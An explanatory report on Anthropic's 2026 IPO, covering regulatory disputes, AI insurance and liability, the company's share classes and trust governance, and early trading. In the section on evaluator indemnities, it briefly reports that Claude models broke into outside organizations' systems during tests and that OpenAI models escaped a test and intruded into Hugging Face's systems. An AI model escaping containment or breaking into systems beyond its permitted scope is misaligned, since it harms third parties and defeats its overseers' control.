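The FTC is using its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices. It can, for example, treat a company's promise to customers as deceptive if a safeguard doesn't work as described. This is a particular problem for Anthropic because it promotes itself as a careful developer but tells investors that its safeguards are incomplete, and investigators could compare the two descriptions. The admission doesn't prove that Anthropic misled anyone, since a company can truthfully advertise a safeguard that sometimes fails.

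### Whether the government singled Anthropic out

The FTC inquiry is poor evidence that Anthropic was singled out, because OpenAI received a subpoena too. The Pentagon dispute is stronger evidence, since Anthropic is the first American company known to have been designated a supply chain risk, and Trump and Hegseth attacked the company by name.

The government's best answer is that Anthropic also behaved differently from other suppliers. Hegseth said the others had never raised Anthropic's concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. If only one company refuses a term, it may well be the only one to lose its contract, even if officials apply the same rule to everyone.

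That would justify the loss of a contract, but not everything else the government did. The Federal Housing Finance Agency also stopped using Claude, although it has no autonomous weapons. Hegseth's ban would have covered an office supplier that sold paper to the army and used Claude to write advertisements. These measures had so little to do with the Pentagon's needs that punishment is the more convincing explanation. It is harder to say whether the surviving designation was also punishment, because it concerns defense work and the D.C. Circuit found a reason for it other than Anthropic's speech.

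Judge Henderson's dissent suggests that other companies also have reason to worry. She warned that whoever replaces Anthropic at the Pentagon will face the same choice between accepting the secretary's terms and risking a designation. If the majority's ruling stands, a rival could gain Anthropic's defense customers and then face the same threat in its next contract negotiation.

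## Insurance, lawsuits and who pays when AI causes harm

Anthropic warns in the S-1 that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might have the capacity to pay for the damage from a catastrophic AI incident, according to Nolan. It adds that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). Anthropic would have to pay for any damage that insurance didn't cover, and if it ran out of money, the victims would bear the remaining losses.

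### How insurance spreads losses

Suppose 10,000 companies each have a 1% chance per year of an AI mistake that costs $1 million. If the mistakes are independent, about 100 companies will file claims in a typical year, and the number will almost never go much above 130. An insurer that charges each company $13,000 collects $130 million, which is enough to cover the claims in nearly every year.

If all 10,000 companies instead use the same model, and the danger is a single flaw with a 1% chance of appearing in any year, the average loss is still $100 million a year. But most years would bring no claims, and in the year the flaw appeared, all the companies would claim at once, for a total of $10 billion. That year's premiums would cover 1.3% of the bill. Signing up more customers, which makes the first insurer safer, would only increase this insurer's losses in its worst year.

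Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said that insurers can't afford a mistake by an AI provider that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses", according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. Anthropic has more than 11,900 large customers, so a flaw in Claude could plausibly cause losses on that scale.

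Insurers have survived very large losses, including more than $30 billion from the attacks of September 11, 2001, after which many stopped covering terrorism until Congress agreed to share future losses. They have committed far less money to AI. OpenAI reportedly obtained cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, and specialist AI policies pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. An AI accident could therefore exceed the available insurance even if its losses were far smaller than those of the worst disaster insurers have paid for.

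Insurers also struggle to price AI coverage. CSIS lists losses ranging from the 812 Canadian dollars that Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Insurers usually can't see how a customer uses AI, and the customers with the riskiest uses have the most reason to buy a policy.

### Liability for what an agent does

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by itself, such as sending emails or making payments. Anthropic's agents can have deep access to a customer's systems and run for days at a time, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026), which draws on the September draft. In the draft, the company warned that customers and users could sue it over what agents do.

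According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*, Anthropic considers several legal questions unsettled. One is whether the law will treat an agent's actions as a product or a service. In much of the United States, a person injured by a defective product doesn't have to prove the maker was careless, but someone harmed by a poor service usually does. Another question is whether the law will treat AI systems like online platforms, which are broadly protected from claims over what their users post.

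Franzen notes that the October S-1 also leaves open when an agent's actions legally bind the organization using it. Anthropic said in the draft that the limits on liability in its contracts might not be "enforceable or adequate". According to CSIS, AI developers typically limit what they owe a business customer to the fees it paid over the previous twelve months.

In an invented example, a food wholesaler pays Anthropic $200,000 a year and lets a Claude agent order its stock. The agent confuses boxes with pallets and orders far too much frozen fish. The supplier delivers it, and after reselling what it can, the wholesaler is $2 million short. Assuming Anthropic would be at fault if the case reached a court, the loss could fall in several ways:

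| Outcome | Supplier | Wholesaler | Anthropic | Wholesaler's insurer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The order doesn't bind the wholesaler | $2 million | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The order binds it and the liability limit holds | 0 | $1.8 million | $0.2 million | 0 |
| The same, but the wholesaler has AI cover | 0 | 0 | $0.2 million | $1.8 million |
| The order binds it and the limit fails | 0 | 0 | $2 million | 0 |

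The table leaves out legal costs and the part of a loss that the customer's insurer doesn't cover. A supplier left with the loss never agreed to the limit, so it might also sue Anthropic directly.

If the same fault hit 1,000 such customers, Anthropic would owe $200 million with the limit and $2 billion without it. Insurance like OpenAI's could cover the $200 million but only a small part of the $2 billion.

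Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has rejected the idea that agents "break loose" on their own. He suggested that liability would fall on the developers or users who instruct them. Under that view, either Anthropic or the wholesaler could be liable, but not the agent. Ferguson also asked whether an innocent user should be held responsible for a result nobody expected.

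### Promises to pay other people's claims

Like several of its competitors, Anthropic has also agreed to cover customers' losses from intellectual property claims, a promise called an indemnity. If a publisher sued a customer over text Claude had written, Anthropic would normally pay. CSIS notes that these indemnities don't cover harms such as injury, defamation, discrimination or fraud, where the ordinary limit on liability applies.

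*Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) highlights indemnities with no upper limit. Franzen finds that some of Anthropic's agreements with the outside organizations that test its models include uncapped liability for certain third-party claims.

An evaluator has good reason to ask for this protection. If a model escaped during a test and damaged a hospital's computers, the hospital could sue the evaluator, which may be a small nonprofit with little money. Without protection, the evaluator might refuse to run the most dangerous tests. Claude models had already broken into outside organizations' systems during tests that another company built. Anthropic's promise supports useful safety work, but it leaves the company with unlimited liability in the tests where its models behave most dangerously.

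A victim who has no contract with the AI company has a harder time getting compensation. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for full records of what the models had done and for $100 million in computing power to support community defenses. OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS described the dispute.

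### Copyright and other private lawsuits

Anthropic's most expensive lawsuit so far was about books. Authors and other copyright holders accused it of downloading datasets that contained their work, according to the *Bartz v Anthropic Case Management Statement* (2026). Anthropic denied infringement and said it had used the books lawfully to train its models. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on the books was fair use, an exception to copyright, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not.

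The parties announced a settlement that August. Anthropic agreed to pay at least $1.5 billion plus interest, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement* (2025) reported. That is about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. US law allows up to $150,000 per work for deliberate infringement, so a jury could have awarded up to about $75 billion. An award that large was unlikely, but Anthropic had raised only $32 billion from investors by October 2025, so even a fraction of that could have ruined the company.

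The settlement also requires Anthropic to destroy the pirated files, according to *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025) by Lieff Cabraser, lawyers for the authors. Authors can still sue over books not on the settlement's list.

Anthropic paid the first of two $450 million installments on 19 August 2026. *Anthropic IPO Preview* says the second is due by 25 September 2027, or 30 days after a "qualifying funding event" if that comes sooner. If the IPO counts as one, the payment is due in December 2026.

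Sellers reports that insurance didn't cover the whole settlement, and EconoFact found it unclear how much Anthropic was paying from its own funds. The settlement is less than a tenth of Anthropic's third-quarter 2026 revenue, so its insurance fell short on a loss much smaller than anything the company would call a catastrophe.

Other cases could bring further costs:

- Music publishers have sued twice. Their first suit, from October 2023, covers about 500 works, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO*, which puts the theoretical maximum at $75 million. The second accuses Anthropic of taking songs from pirate sites, and the publishers expect it to be among the largest US copyright cases that isn't a class action.
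- Reddit accused Anthropic of collecting its users' posts without permission, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. Reddit's complaint also raises privacy, because it accuses Anthropic of training on users' personal data without their consent.
- Elvis Presley's estate has sued for copyright infringement, according to a report that Zeballos-Roig links to.

Anthropic tells investors that it believes in good faith that its training is fair use, but that courts have not "authoritatively resolved" how copyright law applies to such training. *Anthropic's IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026) reproduces the passage. A final ruling against AI training could cost Anthropic far more than damages for past copying, because it might have to buy licenses or train new models without the disputed material.

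### Exclusions and new policies

Most business insurance policies written before the spread of generative AI don't mention it, so they may cover losses it causes by default. Insurers call this "silent" cover. A July 2026 report put more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents in this category. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a specialist insurer, wrote the report with others, including researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI.

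Insurers are now trying to limit their coverage of harm caused by AI. Standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies became available in January 2026, and more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions that year. By April, state regulators had approved over 80% of these requests. W.R. Berkley's version excludes any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer could lose coverage because a plaintiff mentioned AI. Insurers don't have to use an approved exclusion, though, and AIG said it had no current plans to use its own.

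Some insurers are instead offering cover for AI. CFC added explicit AI cover to seven kinds of policy in June 2026. Armilla covers losses from AI errors up to $25 million, and AIUC covers up to $50 million for customers whose agents pass quarterly outside tests. These limits would be ample for the wholesaler but too low for Anthropic.

CSIS argues that if more insurers exclude AI, many businesses will treat AI they can't insure as if it were banned. Anthropic's sales growth in 2026 shows no sign of this yet. But most existing policies still appear to cover AI, so the effect may come only when customers renew them. Customers could then use Claude less or demand that Anthropic accept more of the liability.

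Anthropic's models also make other companies' risks harder to insure. In April, *Anthropic’s Mythos a ‘real, current threat’ to the cyber market* (Intelligent Insurer, 2026) reported that the chief executive of the insurer Arch had warned that Mythos could make losses from cyberattacks faster, larger and more widespread. Arch did not expect Mythos to end cyber insurance, but some insurers doubted that every firm in the market would adapt (Snape, *Can cyber insurance survive the Mythos shock?*). The head of cyber insurance at Liberty later called the warning in Anthropic's S-1 "a signal" (Sellers, *Anthropic’s IPO warning on AI catastrophe risk is “a signal”*).

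Anthropic and OpenAI have reportedly considered setting up captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. Semafor reported in October 2025 that both were also considering using investors' money to settle claims. A captive can organize a company's savings and give it access to reinsurance (insurance for insurers), but Anthropic would still supply most of the money. Its cash and short-term investments are hundreds of times the cover OpenAI had found, but much of it has to pay for computing capacity, and a serious accident would probably reduce Anthropic's sales just as the claims arrived.

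### Who should pay for a catastrophe

Strict liability would make a developer pay for harm its AI caused even if it had been careful. The European Union has moved some way towards this by extending its product liability rules to software and AI for products sold from 9 December 2026. The new rules protect individuals, so they wouldn't help the wholesaler. Strict liability also can't make a company pay more than it has. Shareholders can lose only what they invested, so a developer has too little financial reason to prevent damage larger than its own assets.

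Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, wants governments to require AI companies to carry liability insurance, as nuclear operators must. Insurers would then have a reason to check a developer's safety before covering it. Skeptics reply that insurance can make customers more careless. LawAI accepts that danger but argues that insurers often reduce harm when customers had too little reason to be careful. A developer that could cause more damage than it can pay for is in that position.

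Cyber insurance has a discouraging record. The researchers Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover and enforced security requirements inconsistently. For AI, the required amount of cover is also hard to set. Anthropic probably couldn't buy $10 billion of cover if a law required it. It probably could buy $300 million, but that is about 0.2% of its cash and investments and would hardly change its behavior.

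A government backstop is meant to solve this by paying for losses above a certain level. CSIS prefers a version modeled on the Price-Anderson Act, the 1957 law on nuclear accidents. Each company would first use its own insurance, the whole industry would then contribute to a shared fund, and the government would pay only after that. The AIUC report suggests about $500 million for each company's insurance and tens of billions for the shared fund. If five developers split a $20 billion fund equally, Anthropic could owe $4 billion for a rival's accident. It could afford that, and each developer would have a reason to monitor the others' safety, but companies that were careful would still help pay for accidents caused by those that weren't.

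CSIS points out that a nuclear accident happens at one known site, while a flaw in an AI model could cause losses at thousands of companies, which makes it hard to define which losses count. Unclear wording has already caused long disputes in cyber insurance, such as the one between the drug company Merck and its insurers over about $1.4 billion in losses from a 2017 cyberattack, which they settled in January 2024. The nuclear comparison works better for deciding who should contribute, because only a few companies build the most advanced models.

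The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think fears about insuring AI will prove "exaggerated or unwarranted". They note that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a specialist market to grow as it did for cyberattacks. They are probably right about mistakes like the wholesaler's. Their argument is weaker for a single AI flaw that hits thousands of customers, because insurers have little experience of paying for such an event. The Casualty Actuarial Society, in *Does Project Glasswing Expose P&C Industry’s Glass Jaw?*, describes recent problems at shared cloud providers as near misses.

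Insurers could estimate the size of such a loss before one happens. According to AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, the US terrorism insurance program already asks them to calculate what they would owe after hypothetical attacks, including one that disables several cloud services at once. A similar exercise for a flaw in Claude would help Anthropic decide how much insurance to seek and help Congress decide how large losses should be before a backstop applies.

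## Who controls Anthropic after the listing

Anthropic's board oversees how much the company spends to prevent such losses, and people who bought shares in the offering have almost no say in choosing the directors. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects most of them. The company's seven co-founders control a narrow majority of the ordinary shareholder vote through a single special share.

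### The five classes of stock

Anthropic describes its structure as "novel" on the cover of the S-1. The company has five classes of common stock and offered only Class A to the public.

| Class | Who holds it | Share in profits | Votes on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | Yes | General matters, with 49.9% of the vote between them |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | No | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote |
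| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Electing and removing most of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Certain limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Yes | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote |

Almost everything shareholders decide is a general matter. This includes the election of three of the seven directors, according to Zinner (2026) in *Anthropic After the IPO*. The trust elects the other four.

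Dario and Daniela Amodei control the Class F share together with Christopher Olah, Jared Kaplan, Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish and Jack Clark. Dina (2026) reported in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that Mann, whom Anthropic has often called a co-founder, has no say in how the share is voted.

Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules because one group holds more than half of the general vote. Such companies don't need the majority of independent directors that Nasdaq requires of most others.

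### An ordinary shareholder vote

If a pension fund proposed that Anthropic publish its yearly spending on safety research, and every Class A shareholder voted in favor, the proposal would get 49.9% of the vote. It would still fail if four of the seven founders opposed it, because the Class F share's 50.1% would then count against it.

Suppose three founders support a proposal, three oppose it and one abstains. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that when no majority of the founders agrees, the Class F votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. If 70% of the Class A votes favored the proposal, it would pass with 70% of the total. Public shareholders can therefore decide a question only when the founders are divided. Anthropic warns them that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome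 of any matter".

At many technology companies, founders hold shares with ten or more votes each and lose those votes as they sell. Anthropic's Class F share, by contrast, keeps its 50.1% however many new shares the company issues, and Lichtenberg calculates that a founder could give away 98% of their stock and still help direct the Class F share.

### When founder control ends

The Class F share disappears if fewer than three of the seven founders remain at the company for 90 days. If exactly three remained, two of them could agree to outvote every other shareholder.

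Dina also found that the founders can name ranked successors and keep the names confidential. If successors count towards the minimum of three, the founders' control could outlast their careers, and shareholders wouldn't know who would inherit it.

After the Class F share disappears, Class A holders would elect three directors and decide other general matters. The trust would still elect the other four, so Mowshowitz expects it to run Anthropic from then on.

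### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance in 2023, explained that the trust would at first elect one of five directors and later three, as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. Since February 2026, the trust has had the right to elect four of seven directors.

Anthropic intends the trustees to be independent people with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* contrasts this with the usual arrangement, in which stockholders elect and remove directors, who are often paid in stock. Directors who depend on stockholders for their seats and on the share price for much of their income have strong reasons to care about profit. The trust is meant to make most of Anthropic's directors answerable to the trustees instead of stockholders.

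The trust has five seats, one of which was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, is the chair. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. They serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. They also choose new trustees by majority vote, and neither the founders nor the shareholders have a vote.

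Anthropic states in the S-1 that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). They can't order the company to delay a model, but they can choose directors who might. The board also hires and oversees the chief executive, Dario Amodei, so the four directors the trust elects could together dismiss him.

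This majority is less secure than it sounds because, as Zinner notes, one of the trust's four seats carries an additional approval requirement. If someone else can withhold that approval, the trust fully controls only three of the seven seats.

The trust also has to fill its seats on the board. On 7 October, *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong by the user loops (2026), listed three directors chosen by the trust, three chosen by the stockholders, and one seat vacant since a resignation in May. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive could break a tie. The trust therefore went about five months without the board majority it was entitled to.

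### An attempt to weaken the trust

Only the trust can remove its four directors. Suppose they vote to hold back a new Claude model for six months, and the founders believe the delay will let OpenAI overtake Anthropic. The founders can ask the trustees to replace the directors or give up a board seat, but the trustees can refuse.

The trust's power has no expiry date, but Mowshowitz finds that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. The employees' Class E shares exist partly for such cases. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described them in September as tie-breaker votes on some corporate issues. If the employees sided with the founders, the trustees would have no way to keep their authority; otherwise, the trust would keep its powers and the model would stay unreleased.

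Anyone trying to override the trust would probably have to use the agreement that governs it. The alternative is to change Anthropic's charter, but Delaware law normally requires the board to propose a change before stockholders vote on it, and the trust elects most of the board. Before the IPO, loops reached a similar conclusion from the old charter, under which nobody could convert the trust's share into ordinary stock without the trust's consent. The trust agreement was secret at the time, but Anthropic published it with the S-1.

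Under the earlier rules, a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without its consent, and critics worried that investors such as Amazon and Google might do so. Under the new structure, that concern shifts to the founders and employees.

| Decision | Who can make it | Who can block it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An ordinary shareholder resolution | A majority of the founders | A majority of the founders |
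| Electing three of the directors | A majority of the founders | A majority of the founders |
| Removing the trust's directors | The trust | The trust |
| Dismissing the chief executive | Four of the seven directors | Four of the seven directors |
| Overruling the trust | Founders and employees together | Either group, by refusing |

Employees are an uncertain check on the founders. They work for the founders, many own stock that might lose value if a model were delayed, and Rijo reports that they lose their Class E shares if they join a competitor. But some employees have publicly said that AI could kill everyone, and they might well side with the trust if it wanted to slow down.

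OpenAI's experience suggests how such a fight could go. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, recalls that OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, on 17 November 2023. Employees revolted and investors applied pressure. Four days later Altman was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. OpenAI's employees had no formal vote, but a similar revolt at Anthropic could end in a legally binding one.

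### Amazon, Google and other large shareholders

Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google 13.4%, counting the shares that Google bought in a private sale alongside the IPO but not the underwriters' extra shares. Both hold Class N stock, which carries no vote on general matters. The founders own about a tenth of the company and hold a majority of those votes.

If Amazon sold its shares to an unrelated buyer, the shares would generally become Class A shares and gain votes. This would reduce the influence of other Class A holders but would not change the founders' 50.1%.

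The two companies' real influence comes from their contracts to supply computing power and financing, though Zinner points out that the contracts alone don't show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

Financial investors own much less. The investment firm Coatue had a stake worth about $10.5 billion, or less than 1% of the company, at a target valuation of $1.4 trillion, according to *Anthropic IPO set to price at the top of its range* (Dina, 2026). Anthropic has also put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of its stock, into its own Public Benefit Fund. They were worth about $70 billion at the offering price of $83.

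### The founders' pledges

Each of the seven founders owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth about $19.9 billion at the offering price, and has pledged to give away 80% of that stake. At that price, their combined gifts would total about $112 billion, and each founder would keep roughly $4 billion.

The gifts would reduce the founders' combined holding from about 10% of the company to about 2%, but the founders would still have 50.1% of the general vote. Owning less could make them less tempted to put profit ahead of safety, since they would gain less from a rising share price. But other people would bear nearly all the losses from their mistakes. The founders would also still have $4 billion each in Anthropic stock, so they would still care about its price.

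Rijo found two agreements in the S-1's exhibits that permanently give Dario Amodei the votes on Anthropic shares donated to two charities. The agreements make little difference while the founders agree, because the Class F share already decides the result. They could matter if the founders deadlocked or the Class F share no longer existed.

### What public benefit status requires

Anthropic was set to become the most valuable public benefit corporation, according to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026). On the cover of its S-1, Anthropic acknowledges that its directors must balance its mission against other interests, including profit, but doesn't promise to put the mission first.

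Delaware law gives directors wide discretion over that balance. A director generally meets the duty if the decision is informed, free of personal conflicts of interest, and one that a person of sound judgment could approve. If the board delayed a model for safety reasons and the company lost $5 billion in sales, a stockholder who sued would probably lose. So would one who sued because the board had released a model too early. Public benefit status therefore protects directors who put safety ahead of profit, but does little to make them do so.

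Only stockholders can sue to enforce the duty. At a listed company, those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At $83 a share, that is about 24,100 shares of Anthropic, which a pension fund could easily hold but most individuals could not. Amazon and Google could qualify even though they have no general vote. A person harmed by Claude who owns no shares could still sue over the injury, but not over how the directors balanced their duties.

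Anthropic must also report to its stockholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted its purpose. Investors could use these reports as evidence in a lawsuit, but the company writes them itself.

### Protection from shareholders, and its price

The main argument for founder control is that it protects decisions with long-term benefits. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported in August that the aim was to insulate the founders from outside shareholder pressure. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* argues that without special votes, the seven founders, whose stakes are modest and roughly equal, would have had only limited influence once public shareholders arrived. An investor unhappy about a delayed model could then have rallied support for new directors who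 promised to release it. Under the actual structure, that campaign can't succeed unless the founders are divided.

Unequal voting rights are also common. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with more than one class have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. The difference doesn't show that founder control improves results. Founders of the most promising companies can demand special voting rights because investors are eager for the shares, and those companies might have done well anyway.

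Under this structure, outside shareholders can do very little about bad management except sell their shares. The founders' control also protects them if they decide to take more risks with safety. The trust is the main safeguard if the founders' judgment fails.

Mowshowitz doubts that the trust suits this role, calling it "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Its membership supports his view, since none of the four trustees made a career in AI safety, even though Anthropic lists that first among the kinds of expertise it wants in trustees. Their experience in public health, finance, physics and national security should help them choose competent directors and notice when executives are evading a question. It is less useful for judging whether a model's reassuring test results are reliable, so for that they would have to depend on Anthropic's staff or outside experts. The trustees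 could partly fix this by appointing an AI safety expert to the empty fifth seat, which they can fill without anyone's permission.

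## From the filing to the first weeks of trading

Investors bought Anthropic's shares despite their weak voting rights. The company sold them at $83 on 18 November, above the range it had proposed eight days earlier, and the IPO raised more than any before it. Over the next two weeks the price swung between $73.85 and $115.10. *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week* (Moadel, 2026) gives a price of $109.92 on the afternoon of 2 December.

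### From $2 trillion to a range of $70 to $78

In September, some news outlets reported that Anthropic might seek a valuation of $2 trillion. According to Parekh, Reuters later gave $1.5 trillion as the high end, and major investors pushed for something closer to $1 trillion after the midterm elections on 3 November.

*Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion* (Nolan, 2026) reports that AI stocks fell sharply after the Democrats' gains, as investors feared stricter regulation and closer scrutiny of data center construction. The Nasdaq fell 5.5% in election week, and nearly $2.5 trillion of market value disappeared in one session. On 9 November, shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell more than 4% after its board opened an investigation into reports that Chinese intelligence had targeted its chief executive, Jensen Huang.

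Anthropic's growth had slowed in the third quarter, but its run-rate revenue rose from roughly $71 billion in late September to about $81 billion at the end of October. The fall in price talk was therefore probably due more to the market than to the company.

According to Parekh, banks received a version of the filing late on 9 November that listed a top price of $80 a share and about 867 million shares, which could have raised $69.3 billion. Within hours, Anthropic said the pricing details were inaccurate. The next day, it launched its road show, offering 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each to raise up to $64.4 billion (Anthropic, 2026).

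Parekh relays a Wall Street theory that the withdrawn terms looked set to beat the record $75 billion that SpaceX had raised in June. They would have done so only if the underwriters also sold extra shares. With the usual 15% extra, the withdrawn terms come to about $79.7 billion at the top of the range and the filed terms to $74.0 billion, just under the record. These figures fit the theory well, but Anthropic beat the record eight days later, so avoiding it can't have mattered much.

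### Why the valuations differed

Over ten days, news reports valued Anthropic at $1.02 trillion, $1.3 trillion, $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion. The figures differed both because the share price changed and because the reports used different share counts.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Sets Preliminary $70-to-$78 IPO Range, Targets $1.02 Trillion Valuation* (2026) and Nolan describe the same terms, although Nolan gives a valuation of $1.4 trillion rather than $1.02 trillion. At the top price of $78, the lower valuation implies about 13.1 billion shares and the higher one about 18 billion. The larger count is fully diluted, meaning it includes shares that stock options and other rights could create.

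| Price | When | With 13.1 billion shares | With 18 billion shares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $70 | Bottom of the range, 10 November | $0.92 trillion | $1.26 trillion |
| $78 | Top of the range, 10 November | $1.02 trillion | $1.40 trillion |
| $83 | Offering price, 18 November | $1.09 trillion | $1.49 trillion |
| $111.50 | Opening trade, 19 November | $1.46 trillion | $2.01 trillion |
| $97.17 | First close, 19 November | $1.27 trillion | $1.75 trillion |
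| $109.92 | 2 December | $1.44 trillion | $1.98 trillion |

*Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reported a valuation of $1.5 trillion, which matches the larger count. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) evidently used the smaller one. A reader who compared only these two valuations would think Anthropic had lost $200 billion in value on a day when its shares rose 17%.

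The fully diluted figure is the better guide for a buyer, because people with valuable options will almost certainly turn them into shares. On that basis, the $2 trillion valuation that seemed out of reach in early November equals $111 a share, almost exactly the price of the opening trade.

Parekh attributes the gap between the share counts to stock options and restricted stock. But at $83 a share, the missing 4.9 billion shares were worth about $407 billion, or $77 million for each of Anthropic's 5,300 employees. So the smaller count probably leaves out other shares too, perhaps some that Anthropic owed to holders of its convertible notes.

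### How much Anthropic raised

On the evening it set the price at $83 a share, Anthropic enlarged the offering from 825 million shares to 980 million, according to its pricing notice (Anthropic, 2026). This raised the proceeds from $68.5 billion to $81.3 billion, the figure reported in CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The notice also gave the underwriters an option on another 147 million shares. Two days later, Anthropic (2026) announced that they had used the whole option.

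| | Shares | Value at $83 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size proposed on 10 November | 825 million | $68.5 billion |
| Added on 18 November | 155 million | $12.9 billion |
| **Offering as priced** | **980 million** | **$81.3 billion** |
| Underwriters' option | 147 million | $12.2 billion |
| **Final offering** | **1,127 million** | **$93.5 billion** |
| Private placement | 313 million | $26.0 billion |
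| **Everything sold** | **1,440 million** | **$119.5 billion** |

Existing stockholders sold 23.6 million of these shares for about $2 billion. Anthropic received the other $117.6 billion before fees, about 1.7 times its computing bill for the twelve months starting in October.

The underwriters' option also affects trading. In a typical IPO, the banks sell about 15% more shares than the offering contains and must buy the extra shares afterwards. If the price drops below the offering price, they buy them on the market, which helps support the price. If the price rises, they use the option to buy them from the company instead. Anthropic's banks had bought all 147 million option shares from the company by 20 November, so when the price later fell below $83, they probably had no extra shares left to buy.

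### Chip companies and small investors

The buyers in the private placement were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and a unit of the chip manufacturer TSMC. They had agreed to spend $26 billion on non-voting Class N stock at whatever price the public paid, so the deal depended on the IPO going ahead. Because the sum was fixed, they got 313 million shares at $83, rather than the roughly 333 million they would have received at $78.

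All seven make chips or rent out computing capacity, so they stand to gain when Anthropic spends the money. If a chip company invests $2 billion, gets $3 billion of extra orders as a result and keeps 60% of that after production costs, it earns back $1.8 billion even if its Anthropic shares become worthless. The placement is therefore weak evidence that $83 was a fair price. It is still good financing for Anthropic because shares, unlike the notes it can give Broadcom in place of rent, carry no interest and never have to be repaid.

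Anthropic also set aside an unusually large part of the offering for individual investors. Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, puts it at up to 20%, while Parekh says 5% to 10% is typical. The full 20% would be 196 million of the 980 million shares, worth $16.3 billion at the offering price. EconoTimes reported a separate offer for retail investors in Australia.

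Investors who were allocated shares in the IPO were ahead at the end of the first day. Ten shares cost them $830 and were worth $972 at the close. An investor who bought ten shares on the exchange at the opening price paid $1,115 and was down $143 by the close.

Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Dario Amodei in October to warn that the IPO could bring volatility and risk into the financial system, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026). Her warning about volatility proved right in the first two weeks of trading, at least for people who bought the shares.

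### The first two weeks of trading

Before trading began on 19 November, prices on informal "grey" markets implied a gain of about 27%. The shares opened at $111.50, 34% above the offering price. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026), they fell to near $97 within about half an hour and closed at $97.17.

Early reports credited the debut with lifting the whole market, and the Nasdaq Composite rose in the morning. But by the close it had fallen 2.3%, and worries about AI had pushed the main US indexes to seven-month lows. Some of the decline in Anthropic's shares was therefore probably part of a wider fall.

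On 20 November the stock closed at $88.30, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Anthropic's shares fell the following Monday, even though the Nasdaq 100 rose 5.8% and AI infrastructure stocks surged on Huang's return to Nvidia after a leadership shake-up there. In *Anthropic Fizzles While the Market Sizzles*, Moadel (2026) gave the company's governance and the supply of shares as possible reasons. At its low of $73.85, the stock was 11% below the offering price.

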